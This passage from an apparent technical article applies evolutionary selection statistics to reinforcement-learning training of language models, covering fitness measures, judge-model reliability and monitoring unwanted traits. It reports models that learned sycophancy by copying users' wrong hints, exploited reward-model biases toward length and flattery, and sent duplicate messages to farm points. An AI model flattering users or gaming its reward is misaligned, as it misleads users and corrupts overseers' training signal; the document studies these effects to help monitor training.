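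KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average of log(p′/p) over the new probabilities, and τ sets how expensive it is to move. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. This means that r − τ log(p′/p) has to be the same for every answer to the prompt, where r is the answer's reward. Rearranging gives

ω = exp(r/τ) ÷ Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/τ) and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the prompt's average reward from every r leaves the update unchanged, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes, because Z shrinks by the same factor. We can therefore replace r with the advantage, A:

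ω = exp(A/τ) ÷ (average of exp(A/τ))

So the advantage acts as the logarithm of fitness, apart from a scale and a constant. If the step is small, we can write η for 1/τ and use the approximation

ω ≈ 1 + ηA

The covariance of ω with a trait is then η times the covariance of A with that trait. Regressing the advantage A on the traits therefore gives the correct selection gradients up to a common factor of η, which doesn't affect their signs or relative sizes.

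In the earlier prompt, three of the eight rollouts were correct, so the advantages are 0.625 for correct answers and −0.375 for incorrect ones. With η = 0.1, the exact ratios are 1.063 for correct answers and 0.962 for incorrect ones, and the approximation gives 1.0625 and 0.9625. With η = 5, the exact ratio for an incorrect answer is 0.018, but the approximation gives −0.875, which is impossible because the ratio cannot be negative.

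Large steps also affect the estimated curvature, γ. If the advantage rises linearly with a normally distributed trait, ω rises exponentially, and the formula for log-linear models gives γ = β². When β is 0.05, γ is a negligible 0.0025, but when β is 0.5, γ is 0.25, which looks like disruptive selection even though the reward has no curvature.

Real training only approximates this update. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, studied the method behind the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models, which trains the log-ratio of each answer to match A/τ. This is close to the ideal update when τ is large. When τ is small, matching A/τ exactly would make the probabilities add up to more than 1, so the method changes them less. If 10% of answers are correct and τ is 0.1, the ideal update leaves incorrect answers with about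 0.05% of their former probability, while under Xu and colleagues' formula they keep about 28%. Answers with higher advantages still gain more, but the difference in fitness is much smaller than the advantages suggest.

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) describes. A correct answer then has an advantage of 1.29 if three of eight rollouts are correct and 2.65 if only one is. The analyst should use whichever version of the advantage the training program used.

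Ordinary gradient steps also depend on how common an answer already is. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives this for a simple model with one adjustable score for each answer. Each score changes in proportion to the answer's advantage multiplied by its current probability. If two answers have the same advantage but probabilities of 0.4 and 0.04, the more common answer's score changes ten times as much. A *natural gradient*, which corrects for this, gives the *replicator equation* from evolutionary theory, in which each type grows at a rate equal to its advantage. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the idealized update also becomes the replicator equation as its steps get smaller.

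Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested a prediction of this kind on a model with 7 billion parameters. They looked at entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. For natural gradients, the theory predicts that

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log-probability, A)

*No Free Lunch* (2025) derives a formula for the change in entropy over whole answers. It resembles the Price equation, with log-probability as the trait and the advantage in place of fitness. Entropy should fall when the answers that are already probable also have high advantages. Jin and colleagues recorded the covariance between log-probability and advantage for single tokens, along with the version for ordinary gradients, under five training set-ups. Neither correlated more than weakly with the measured changes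 in entropy.

They suspect that AdamW, a variant of Adam, causes the mismatch, because it rescales each step using past gradients and the theory assumes no such rescaling. Both quantities also fluctuated a lot from step to step, so noise may account for some of the mismatch. Still, the mismatch is a reason not to assume that an update follows the advantage. In Soubki and colleagues' experiments, the estimates that closely tracked trait changes used ω.

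Researchers who have both measures can check how well they agree. Borgstede's theory of animal learning has an equation for this, the *covariance based law of effect*:

change in behaviour = reinforcing power × Cov(fitness proxy, behaviour) + everything else

A fitness proxy is a quantity that predicts fitness, as food predicts an animal's survival. Its reinforcing power is the slope of fitness on the proxy. In a training run, the advantage is the proxy, and we can estimate its reinforcing power by regressing fitness ω on it. If the slope is near zero, we can learn little from the advantage about what the update did. Even if the slope is steep, the part of ω that the advantage doesn't explain may be correlated with the trait z, so it is worth comparing Cov(ω, z) with the change that the advantage predicts.

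A workable rule is to use ω for short answers and adjacent checkpoints, and the advantage for long answers once a check on shorter answers has shown that the update follows the advantage. I prefer this rule, but it would be hard to justify for every run.

### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Whichever measure we use, we should compare each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model gets one easy and one hard question, and writes equal numbers of shorter and longer answers to each.

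| Prompt | Length in tokens | Success rate | Average advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 100 | 80% | −0.05 |
| Easy | 200 | 90% | +0.05 |
| Hard | 500 | 10% | −0.05 |
| Hard | 600 | 20% | +0.05 |

On each question, an extra 100 tokens raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. But regressing success on length across all the answers gives a decrease of 16 points per extra 100 tokens, because answers to the hard question are longer and succeed less often.

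The update cannot act on that difference between questions, because the developers decide how often each prompt appears and training only moves probability between answers to the same prompt. *CoRPO* (2025) points out that GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, whether or not they are correct. A poor answer to a hard question can therefore have a higher fitness than a good answer to an easy one.

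In the example, using the advantage as fitness gives the right covariance with length, but dividing by the variance of length across all the answers makes the slope 17 times too small, because most of that variance comes from the difference between the two questions. Subtracting each prompt's average from the trait as well as from the reward gives the correct slope of 0.1 per 100 tokens. To standardize the trait, we should likewise use its standard deviation within prompts.

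The same applies to ω, whose true average is 1 on every prompt. Differences between prompts therefore increase a trait's variance but not its covariance with ω.

Biologists do something similar when a population contains distinct classes, such as juveniles and adults. In the standard procedure, which Borgstede describes, they apply the Price equation within each class and then take a weighted average. They weight each class by its reproductive value, which is how much it contributes to the future population. In a training run, the natural choice is to weight each prompt by how often it appears.

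### Including the KL penalty

Many training runs also charge the model for moving away from a fixed *reference model*, usually the one it started from. This KL penalty is separate from the charge in the idealized update, which only limits the size of each step. Including both, with κ for the strength of the penalty, the best update is

ω ∝ exp([r − κ log(p/p_ref)] ÷ (τ + κ))

where p_ref is the answer's probability under the reference model. The quantity in square brackets takes the place of the reward. An answer that has already become much more probable than it was under the reference model loses fitness, and one that has become less probable gains some.

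Suppose that long answers earn a reward of 1 and short ones 0.8, that κ is 0.1, and that the reference model writes long answers 10% of the time. The model stops changing when 45% of its answers are long. At that point the odds of a long answer have risen by a factor of e² (about 7.4), and the penalty offsets the extra reward for long answers. An analyst who used the reward alone would still find strong selection for length, although ω would be 1 for every answer.

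*Advantage Matching* (2026) reaches a matching result for the end of training. The best possible model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of an advantage divided by κ, if the advantage includes the penalty. Frank's framework also supports counting the penalty as part of fitness, because fitness there describes the actual change in frequencies, including the effect of forces that hold a population back.

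The advantages in a training log may leave out the penalty, κ log(p/p_ref). In Soubki and colleagues' experiments on internal activity, for example, the program calculated advantages from correctness alone and added the penalty separately. ω already includes the penalty, but anyone using advantages that omit it has to subtract it from the reward, on the same scale, before comparing rollouts.

Regressing the reward and the penalty on the traits separately is also useful. The two sets of coefficients add up to those for the total, so they show whether a peak at an intermediate length comes from the reward or from the penalty for departing from the reference model.

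Other terms in the training formula need the same treatment. Some methods give a bonus for varied output. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that in one family of learning rules this bonus adds a second term to the replicator equation. The term pushes all options towards equal probability, much as mutation does, so rare answers can become more common without earning more reward.

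### What outsiders can calculate

Outside researchers often have only a few public checkpoints. They cannot calculate the advantage without the reward rule, and they usually don't know the training prompts either. If they can run the models, they can calculate ω on their own prompts, but public checkpoints tend to be many updates apart, and ω is least reliable over such long gaps.

A simpler method is to sample new answers from both checkpoints on the same prompts. For a trait that depends only on the text, the later checkpoint's average minus the earlier checkpoint's average is the selection differential, S. The earlier checkpoint's answers also provide P, the covariances between traits within prompts, so β = P⁻¹S gives the directional gradients without a fitness value for any single answer. The quadratic regression is also possible, because the average of ωz² over the earlier checkpoint's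 answers equals the average of z² over the later checkpoint's. Outsiders who can only query a model can use this method if both versions are available.

Soubki and colleagues used new samples in this way to check their estimates over the gap of three updates. The two methods mostly agreed, but for one internal feature the selection term was +0.009 using ω and −0.042 using the new samples (95% interval −0.065 to −0.018).

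When two checkpoints are close together, using ω gives a much more precise estimate than sampling new answers from each, because ω compares the same answers under both models. If ω has a standard deviation of 0.1 and is only loosely related to the trait, new sampling would need about 200 times as many answers from each checkpoint to be as precise. If the relation is still loose, new sampling becomes the better choice once the effective sample size falls below about a third of the actual sample size.

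Gradients from distant checkpoints describe the net change over the interval. If training favoured longer answers for the first thousand updates and shorter ones for the next thousand, comparing only the checkpoints at the start and end would not reveal the switch.

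## Scoring the behaviours as traits

The regression needs a number for each trait of each rollout. Length is already a number, but most behaviours that worry developers, such as flattery or overconfidence, are not, so someone has to write a rule for scoring them in each rollout.

### Counts, ratings and activations

Counts are the easiest scores to produce. A short program can count tokens or tool calls (requests to outside software, such as a search engine) in thousands of rollouts, and it always returns the same number for the same text. But the count may not capture the behaviour. A program that counts hedging words such as "perhaps" will miss the hedge "check this with a doctor" and include a "perhaps" in a quoted poem, and running it again will reproduce both errors.

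A *judge model* is a language model that rates each rollout against written instructions, for instance from 0 for no hedging to 5 for hedging every claim. It can rate almost anything people can describe, but each rating requires a model call, and the same text may get a 3 on one call and a 4 on the next. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 and found that judges agreed best with people on the 0–5 scale.

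The steps on such a scale may be uneven. If the real gap between 4 and 5 is wider than the gap between 1 and 2, a steady rise in fitness with hedging will curve upwards when we plot fitness against the rating. The size of γ therefore depends on the judge's scale, but uneven steps can't move a true peak from between the extremes to either end.

The third option is to measure activity inside the model. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, some of which match recognizable concepts. A rollout's score on each feature was that feature's highest activation on any token of the answer. One pass through the model scores every feature, but this requires the model's weights.

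Internal scores can also drift, since an update may change how the model represents the concept being measured. Soubki and colleagues prevented this by measuring at layer 12 and training only the later layers, which they concede may be impractical in real training runs. A simpler fix is to score every rollout using the same fixed checkpoint, whichever checkpoint generated it. The score then depends only on the text, as a count does. However, it describes how the fixed checkpoint represents the answer rather than what happens inside the new checkpoint.

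### Why a yes/no score cannot reveal a peak

In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, a rollout scored 1 if its answer matched a wrong hint in the prompt and 0 if it did not. A score like this is fine for estimating β, but it cannot give γ. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the squared column in the regression is a copy of the trait column:

w = a + bz + qz² = a + (b + q)z

The data determine the sum b + q but not its parts. Suppose rollouts without a hedge have an average relative fitness of 0.9 and those with one have 1.1, so the sum is 0.2. A straight line with b = 0.2 and q = 0 fits perfectly. So does a curve with b = 1.2 and q = −1, which peaks at 0.6, and so does one with b = −0.8 and q = 1, which has a valley at 0.4. Standardizing doesn't help, because the trait still has only two values. Many statistics programs will drop one of the columns, but a regression with a penalty may split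 the sum between them and print a meaningless γ. (The cross-term between two different yes/no traits is still possible to estimate, because their product isn't a copy of either.)

The simplest remedy is a graded score, such as the judge's 0–5 rating or the share of sentences that contain a hedge, which still gives one row of the table per rollout. The score needs at least three grades. With only three, γ depends entirely on how the middle grade compares with the other two, so the middle grade can't be rare.

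Another remedy is to sample many rollouts and use the rate at which the behaviour occurs. But a rate over 20 rollouts on the same prompt is a property of the prompt, so each row would represent a prompt instead of a rollout. The average ω is 1 on every prompt, so there would be no differences in fitness to explain.

We could instead group rollouts that share an opening. For each prompt, we would sample several openings, continue each one 20 times and record how often the continuations hedge. Openings to the same prompt compete with each other, and an opening's fitness is its own probability ratio. The gradients would describe selection on openings that tend to lead to hedging. The measured hedging rates are noisy. If the true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, chance accounts for about 34% of the observed variance with 10 continuations per opening and about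 12% with 40.

Rates for whole models are easy to misread. Suppose hedging raises the reward on the 30% of prompts whose answers are uncertain and lowers it on the rest. The best possible model hedges on only those prompts, so a comparison of models could show reward peaking at an intermediate rate of hedging, even though no single prompt favours an intermediate amount. Selection is directional on both kinds of prompt, but in opposite directions. A yes/no score is enough to show this if we analyse the two kinds separately.

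### How consistent judge models are

Judges score concrete behaviours consistently when they rate them more than once. In *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), judges repeatedly rated records of AI agents at work. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, their repeat ratings scored 0.93 for how efficiently the agent worked and 0.91 for its choice of tools. Agreement was lower for the quality of its plans and the consistency of its logic. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), three judges from different companies rated narratives by simulated students for signs of ADHD. Agreement between the judges ranged from 0.72 to 0.92 depending on the condition, although the 95% interval for the lowest figure ran from 0.25 to 0.87.

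Agreement with people can be much worse. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and judge ratings of 300 samples of model behaviour. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between samples, was 0.51 for guardedness, 0.45 for verbosity, 0.16 for boldness and 0.12 for deference. Even these figures overstate the agreement, because the researchers picked the samples to cover a wide range of scores. For verbosity, a word count would probably be a better trait than a judge's rating.

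A judge can also be consistently wrong. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of points. The judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing from the answers and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. Repeating a question mostly measures the randomness in the judge's sampling, so Zhu recommends varying the wording of the instructions as well.

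### What random error does to the gradients

Suppose the score we observe, x, is the true score z plus a random error e that is unrelated to the trait or to fitness. The score's *reliability* is the share of its variance that is real:

λ = Var(z) ÷ [Var(z) + Var(e)]

The random error is uncorrelated with fitness, so Cov(w, x) equals Cov(w, z) and the error doesn't bias the selection differential in the trait's original units. The slope is that covariance divided by the variance of the scores. The error inflates this variance, so the slope shrinks by a factor of λ.

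Curvature shrinks more. Rollouts with extreme ratings probably got them partly by luck. If z and e are both normal and we measure scores from their mean, the expected true score of a rollout rated x is λx, and the expected square of its true score is λ²x² plus a constant. Putting these into w = α + βz + ½γz² gives

expected w = constant + λβx + ½λ²γx²

With λ = 0.7, the estimated slope is 70% of its true size and the estimated curvature is 49%. The apparent peak also moves away from the mean, from −β/γ to −β/(λγ), so a peak that is really one point above the mean appears to be 1.43 points above it. Scoring error can therefore make a real intermediate optimum appear to lie outside the observed range.

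Measurement error also inflates the standard deviation of the observed scores, so dividing the scores by it hides some of the bias. Dingemanse, Araya-Ajoy and Westneat (2021), in *Most Published Selection Gradients Are Underestimated*, show that error multiplies standardized slopes by √λ and standardized curvatures by λ, where λ is the fraction of the variance in observed scores that is not due to error.

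| Reliability (λ) | Slope kept, original units | Curvature kept, original units | Slope kept, standardized | Curvature kept, standardized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 95% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 49% | 84% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 71% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 9% | 55% | 30% |

Dingemanse and colleagues examined 325 standardized gradients published in *Evolution* between 2010 and 2019 and found that 59% came from traits that biologists had measured only once. Most of the rest used averages of a few measurements, which reduces the bias without removing it. Among the traits they list, reliability was 0.9 for the area of a warbler's facial mask but 0.06 for the length of a treehopper's whine. At the lower reliability, an estimated standardized curvature is only 6% of its true size.

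Unlike an animal's behaviour, which changes from day to day, a rollout's text is fixed, so all of the error in its score comes from the scorer. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) follows a convention from human testing and treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable for a judge. That is too lenient for our purpose, since half of the curvature is lost at 0.7. The judges' agreement with people is more worrying. If people and judges are equally reliable and make independent errors, their agreement estimates λ, and curvature in original units would keep about a quarter of its size for guardedness and about 1% for deference.

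### Estimating the reliability and correcting for it

One can estimate λ by having the judge rate a sample of rollouts several times under different wordings. The variance between ratings of the same rollout estimates Var(e). The variance of the rollouts' average ratings estimates the true variance plus Var(e)/k, where k is the number of ratings per rollout.

Suppose that, with two ratings each, the variance between ratings of the same rollout is 0.30 and the variance of the averages is 0.85. The true variance is then 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70, and a single rating has λ = 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30) = 0.70. The average of k ratings has a reliability of

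λₖ = kλ ÷ [1 + (k − 1)λ]

which is 0.82 for two ratings and 0.92 for five. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which repeated each judgement 50 times, the gains from pooling tailed off after about 20.

We should estimate λ on our own rollouts, within prompts, because reliability depends on how much the rated answers differ. In Zhu's simulations, the reliability coefficient of a judge with a constant error rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on the spread of the answers. Rollouts on one prompt usually differ less than rollouts on different prompts. If three quarters of the true variance of 0.70 lies between prompts, only 0.175 is left within them, and λ falls to 0.37.

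The easiest correction is to subtract the prompt's average from each score, multiply the result by λ and run the regression as usual. This is the same as dividing the slope by λ and the curvature by λ². The standard errors grow by the same factors, so the correction can't make an insignificant result significant. If the trait explains little of the variation in fitness and λ is 0.7, we need about 1.4 times as many rollouts to estimate β as precisely as with perfect scores, and about twice as many for γ. When the judge is the main expense, it is better to rate more rollouts once each than to rate the same ones repeatedly, unless λ is below about 0.4. We still need to rate some rollouts repeatedly to estimate λ.

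Dingemanse and colleagues compared corrections based on reliability with two kinds of statistical model that estimate the error and the gradients together. All the methods were accurate, and the errors-in-variables model was the most precise.

None of these methods removes systematic error. If the judge tends to overrate hedging in longer answers, its errors are correlated with length, and repeated ratings will look consistent despite them. If the same judge also supplies the reward, its errors affect fitness too. Comparing its scores with human ratings of a few hundred rollouts can help show whether its errors are related to length or any other trait in the regression.

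If pooling prompts makes the gradients too small, better ratings won't fix that either. Dobson, Pick and colleagues examine the same bias in animals that compete only within their own environment in *The use of multi-response models to improve inferences about natural selection*.

### Which traits to include

Chong, Fung and Stinchcombe (2018), in *A note on measuring natural selection on principal component scores*, show how much less precise selection gradients can become when traits are near-duplicates. They measured when *Arabidopsis* plants flowered and for how long, two traits with a correlation of −0.95. Each was strongly related to the number of fruits when they analysed it alone (−0.37 ± 0.05 for flowering time and 0.35 ± 0.06 for duration). When they included both in a regression with three other traits, the gradients were −0.30 ± 0.19 and 0.05 ± 0.18, and neither was significant.

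They then replaced the five traits with weighted combinations of them, called principal components. They dropped the combination that varied least and converted the results back into gradients for the original traits, which gave −0.17 ± 0.05 and 0.17 ± 0.06. These estimates look far more precise, but the dropped combination contained most of the information needed to distinguish the two traits' effects, so the method was bound to give them gradients of similar size and opposite sign. Chong and colleagues also know of no equivalent method for curvature. For rollouts, keeping only one of tokens, words and characters is simpler.

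Leaving out a trait that matters can hide the direction of selection on another. *Regularized regression can improve estimates of multivariate selection*, by Sztepanacz and Houle, gives an example in which two traits with a correlation of 0.7 had true slopes of 5 and −2. With the first trait left out, the estimated slope for the second was 0.35 ± 0.47 rather than −2. An analysis of hedging should therefore include length and anything else the reward might depend on.

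Scoring error has a similar effect. Suppose that an answer's confidence has a true gradient of 0.10, that length has no effect on fitness, and that the two have a correlation of 0.6. If we count length exactly but score confidence with λ = 0.7, the regression gives confidence a slope of only 0.06 and gives length 0.024, in units of the true standard deviations. Length picks up some of the effect that the noisy score misses. Dividing each slope by its own λ would not help, because length already has a λ of 1. Instead, we should remove the error from the covariance matrix:

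β = (P − E)⁻¹S

where P is the covariance matrix of the observed scores and E is the covariance matrix of their errors, estimated from the repeated ratings. In the example, this gives 0.10 and zero. If one call to the judge rates several traits, their errors may be correlated, and E has to include those covariances as well.

When the traits are internal features, there can be too many for ordinary regression, which has no unique answer when traits outnumber rollouts. Soubki and colleagues tracked only 15 of the 32,768 features in their autoencoder, choosing most of them because they correlated with reward. Picking traits this way exaggerates their importance if we measure them on the same rollouts, so the researchers ranked the features on one set of rollouts and confirmed the correlations on another.

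### Keeping the units fixed during training

A standardized gradient depends on how much the trait varies, so it can change during training even if selection does not. *Comparing Strengths of Directional Selection* (Hereford, Hansen and Houle, 2004) gives an example in which equally steep selection produces a gradient of 0.45 in one population and 0.39 in one where the trait varies less.

The difference can be much larger in a training run, because models often become less varied as they learn. Suppose each extra token raises relative fitness by 0.0005 throughout training, while the standard deviation of length falls from 400 tokens to 100. If we standardize by each checkpoint's own standard deviation, β falls from 0.20 to 0.05, and a constant curvature would appear to fall by a factor of 16. We should instead choose one checkpoint, such as the first, and divide by its standard deviation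 throughout. We should still subtract the current average for each prompt, so that β describes selection around the model's present behaviour. For traits with a true zero, such as length, Hereford and colleagues prefer to divide by the mean, but the mean must also come from a fixed checkpoint.

We should also use the same standard deviation for all prompts. If we divided by each prompt's own, a difference of ten tokens on a prompt with answers of similar length could count as much as a difference of 500 on another. In *On the standardization of fitness and traits in comparative studies*, De Lisle and Svensson (2017) found that the choice between standardizing within groups and across them can reverse a study's conclusions when average fitness differs between groups. They also found that few biologists explained their choice.

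The judge has to stay the same too. Companies update and retire their models, so rating each checkpoint as it appears risks a change of judge partway through. It is safer to save the rollouts and have one version of the judge rate them all at the end, in random order.

Even with the same judge, λ will fall as the rollouts become more alike. If the error variance stays at 0.30 while the true variance drops from 0.70 to 0.20, λ drops from 0.7 to 0.4, and the curvature we observe is 16% of its true size instead of 49%. Stabilizing selection would seem to have weakened by two thirds when it had not changed, so we need to re-estimate λ at every checkpoint.

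## Estimating which behaviours are pushed up or down

Once every rollout has a fitness value and a set of trait scores, estimating directional selection takes only a few lines of code.

1. Sample several rollouts per prompt from the earlier of two adjacent checkpoints.
2. Score each rollout's traits, and calculate its fitness as the probability ratio ω or, for long answers, the advantage.
3. Subtract the prompt's average from each trait score, then divide by the trait's standard deviation at a fixed checkpoint.
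4. For each trait, multiply every rollout's fitness by its adjusted score. Add up the products and divide by the number of rollouts minus the number of prompts. This gives the selection differential, S. (With eight rollouts per prompt, dividing by the number of rollouts would make S too small by an eighth.)
5. Calculate P, the covariances between the adjusted scores, with the same divisor, and subtract the covariances of the scoring errors.
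6. Solve β = P⁻¹S. If the scoring error is negligible, a linear regression of fitness on the adjusted scores gives the same answer.
7. Bootstrap steps 4 to 6 to get standard errors. Resample whole prompts, because rollouts on the same prompt are not independent.
8. Score fresh rollouts from both checkpoints and check that the change in each trait's average matches S.

If fitness is the advantage, step 8 can check the signs and proportions of the differentials but not their size.

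### A worked case: hedging and checking

Suppose a developer notices that a model hedges more as training goes on, and wants to know whether the reward favours hedging. The developer scores the rollouts for hedging and for checking one's work, such as redoing a calculation before answering. The two standardized traits have a correlation of 0.6, and their selection differentials are 0.12 for hedging and 0.20 for checking. The two-trait formula gives

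β for hedging = (0.12 − 0.6 × 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.6²) = 0
β for checking = (0.20 − 0.6 × 0.12) ÷ (1 − 0.6²) = 0.20

So hedging becomes more common only because it accompanies checking. A set of 100 rollouts with these statistics illustrates why.

| Type of rollout | Number before the update | Relative fitness | Expected number after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checks and hedges | 40 | 1.2 | 48 |
| Checks only | 10 | 1.2 | 12 |
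| Hedges only | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Neither | 40 | 0.8 | 32 |

The number of rollouts that hedge rises from 50 to 56, and the number that check rises from 50 to 60. The standard deviation of each trait is 0.5, so these changes are 0.12 and 0.20 standard deviations. But among rollouts that check, those that hedge are no fitter than those that don't, and the same is true among rollouts that don't check.

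A gradient can have the opposite sign to the differential. If the differential for hedging had been 0.05, its gradient would have been −0.11. Hedging would still have increased, even though hedged answers did worse than unhedged answers with the same amount of checking.

### When to use each number

The selection differential is the number to use for predicting what the model will do more of after an update. If hedging has a positive differential, users will get more hedged answers whether training favours hedging itself or a trait that goes with it, so anyone monitoring a run for unwanted behaviour should look at the differential first. The differential also doesn't depend on which other traits we measured.

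The gradient helps to explain the change and to predict the effect of an intervention by the developer. Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unwanted trait. In the example, keeping hedging at its present level would require a penalty that gives it a gradient of −0.12. But this would also reduce the differential for checking from 0.20 to 0.20 − 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.128, slowing its growth by 36%. It would be better to get the model to write more answers that check without hedging. If this halved the correlation to 0.3, the differential for hedging would also halve, to 0.06, and checking would grow as fast as it did without the penalty.

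These predictions assume that the gradients reflect cause and effect, and that the correlation comes from the right population. For example, the correlation between answer length and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true) can be positive or negative. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a model trained to exploit only a reward model's bias towards long answers also became more sycophantic, and one trained to exploit only its bias towards sycophancy also wrote longer answers. But in the answers that *Reward Bias Substitution* itself examines, the sycophantic ones tend to be shorter.

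### The hitchhiking experiments

Soubki and colleagues tested the differentials in three settings. The simplest used a table of action probabilities instead of a language model, with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. Each of the 8,192 prompt-action pairs had a hidden quality that determined its chance of earning a reward. Each pair also either had or lacked a certain trait. The researchers made the trait more common among high-quality pairs in some runs and among low-quality pairs in others, but the trait itself never affected the reward.

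The table was trained with GRPO for 2,000 updates, with the same reward in every run. The trait spread when it was positively correlated with quality and declined when the correlation was negative. This is the paper's clearest demonstration of hitchhiking, because the trait was built to have no effect on the reward.

The table was small enough for them to calculate the covariance of ω with the trait exactly, and this covariance matched the change in the trait's average to within the computer's precision. They then estimated the covariance from samples, as one must for a language model. With 64 or more sampled pairs per update, the estimated total change was within 0.005 of the true change, on a scale from 0 to 1. With smaller samples, the error reached 0.024.

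#### Copying a user's hints

For the sycophancy experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Some runs had no suggested answers. In the others, each question came with a user's suggested answer, which was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They ran each setting three times with different random seeds.

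The researchers measured sycophancy on a fixed set of 512 questions, asking each one with two different wrong hints. The score is how often the model chose a wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus how often it chose that option when the hint suggested the other one. A model that ignores hints scores 0 and one that always copies them scores 1. Counting agreement with a single wrong hint would overstate sycophancy, because a model that is bad at arithmetic will sometimes pick the suggested option by accident.

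By the end of training, one of the three runs with 50% accurate hints followed almost every wrong hint, as did two of three at 75% and two of three at 90%. In the other settings, the hint had almost no effect by then. For each setting, the researchers summed the covariances over all 100 updates and averaged the totals across the three seeds. The result was always within 0.016 of the change they measured from separate samples.

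With four options, a hint that is correct 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. So the model learned to copy hints only in settings where copying worked better than guessing. Soubki and colleagues count this as hitchhiking because the reward rule doesn't include hints. But copying a hint that is right 75% of the time earns the reward 75% of the time without doing any arithmetic, so it is a shortcut to the reward, unlike the foxes' floppy ears, which did nothing to make them tamer.

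#### Features inside the model

The third experiment tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, a model with 2 billion parameters, during 20 updates on grade-school mathematics problems. Before training, five of the features had a positive correlation with reward (about 0.25), five had a negative one (about −0.38), and five had almost none. The positive features generally became more active and the negative ones less active, while the neutral ones stayed near their starting levels overall. Most of these changes happened in the first three to five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving long after that.

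For each update, the researchers compared the change predicted from the covariance with the change they measured from fresh answers. Across the ten features that had correlated with reward, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.98, and the slope was 1.02. Leaving out the first three updates, when the changes were largest, lowered the correlation only to 0.97.

In these runs, each answer's scores stayed fixed. When the researchers trained every layer, the scores also changed. The transmission term, which accounts for those changes, was on average 55% as large as the measured change for the positive features, but only 2% as large for the negative ones.

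#### What the agreement means

The Price equation holds for any update, so the close agreement between the estimates and the measurements tests only the sampling and the scoring. The experiments show that about 500 to 1,000 short answers per update are enough to estimate the differential well in small models. The estimates would have matched the measurements just as well if the updates had been random, so the agreement doesn't show that the reward caused the change.

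The calculation also needs the later checkpoint, so developers can't use it as a warning before an update. The equation doesn't guarantee that a feature's correlation with reward before training will predict whether the feature rises or falls, but in these runs it usually did. This is some evidence that differentials based on the reward can serve as an early warning.

Soubki and colleagues estimated neither partial gradients nor curvature, so we can't tell from their results which of the ten features the reward was directly associated with. Their table would be good for testing the gradients. A regression on the trait alone should show selection on it, and adding the hidden quality to the regression should bring the trait's gradient close to zero.

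Unrewarded behaviour can also spread because the model generalizes. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during parts of a game, and learned to send duplicates. It also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. The duplicate entries may have happened to occur in successful rollouts, or learning to repeat messages may have made the model more inclined to repeat itself elsewhere. To distinguish these explanations, we could calculate the differential for duplicate entries with both measures of fitness. If it is positive with ω but near zero with the advantage, generalization is the better explanation.

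### Regressions on human preferences

A similar regression has been in use since at least 2023 to find out what people reward when they choose between two answers. Developers often train a *preference model* on such choices and use its score as the reward. The usual assumption is that

log-odds of preferring answer A to answer B = reward of A − reward of B

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as politeness and truthfulness, a logistic regression of people's choices between two answers on the differences in those answers' features recovers the weights. Each weight is the change in reward per unit of one feature, with the others held constant. For a small update, the directional gradients would be proportional to these weights. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cancel out.

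Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied this method to 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public collection of human choices. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then entered all the features in one regression. The regression predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Any single feature changed the probability that people would prefer an answer by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive.

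Two of the traits were near-duplicates. One was agreement with views the user had stated, and the other was agreement with views the user had implied. The regression couldn't reliably separate their effects, so the two were reported together.

Sycophancy can decline despite a positive weight on agreement, because truthfulness also had a positive weight and the two can be negatively correlated. Suppose agreement has a gradient of 0.05, truthfulness has a gradient of 0.20, and their correlation is −0.5. The differential for agreement is then 0.05 − 0.5 × 0.20 = −0.05, so sycophancy would decline. Sharma and colleagues found similarly mixed effects when they optimized answers against Claude 2's preference model, which Anthropic had trained partly on these choices. Picking the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, but some kinds increased during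 reinforcement learning.

#### Finding the features automatically

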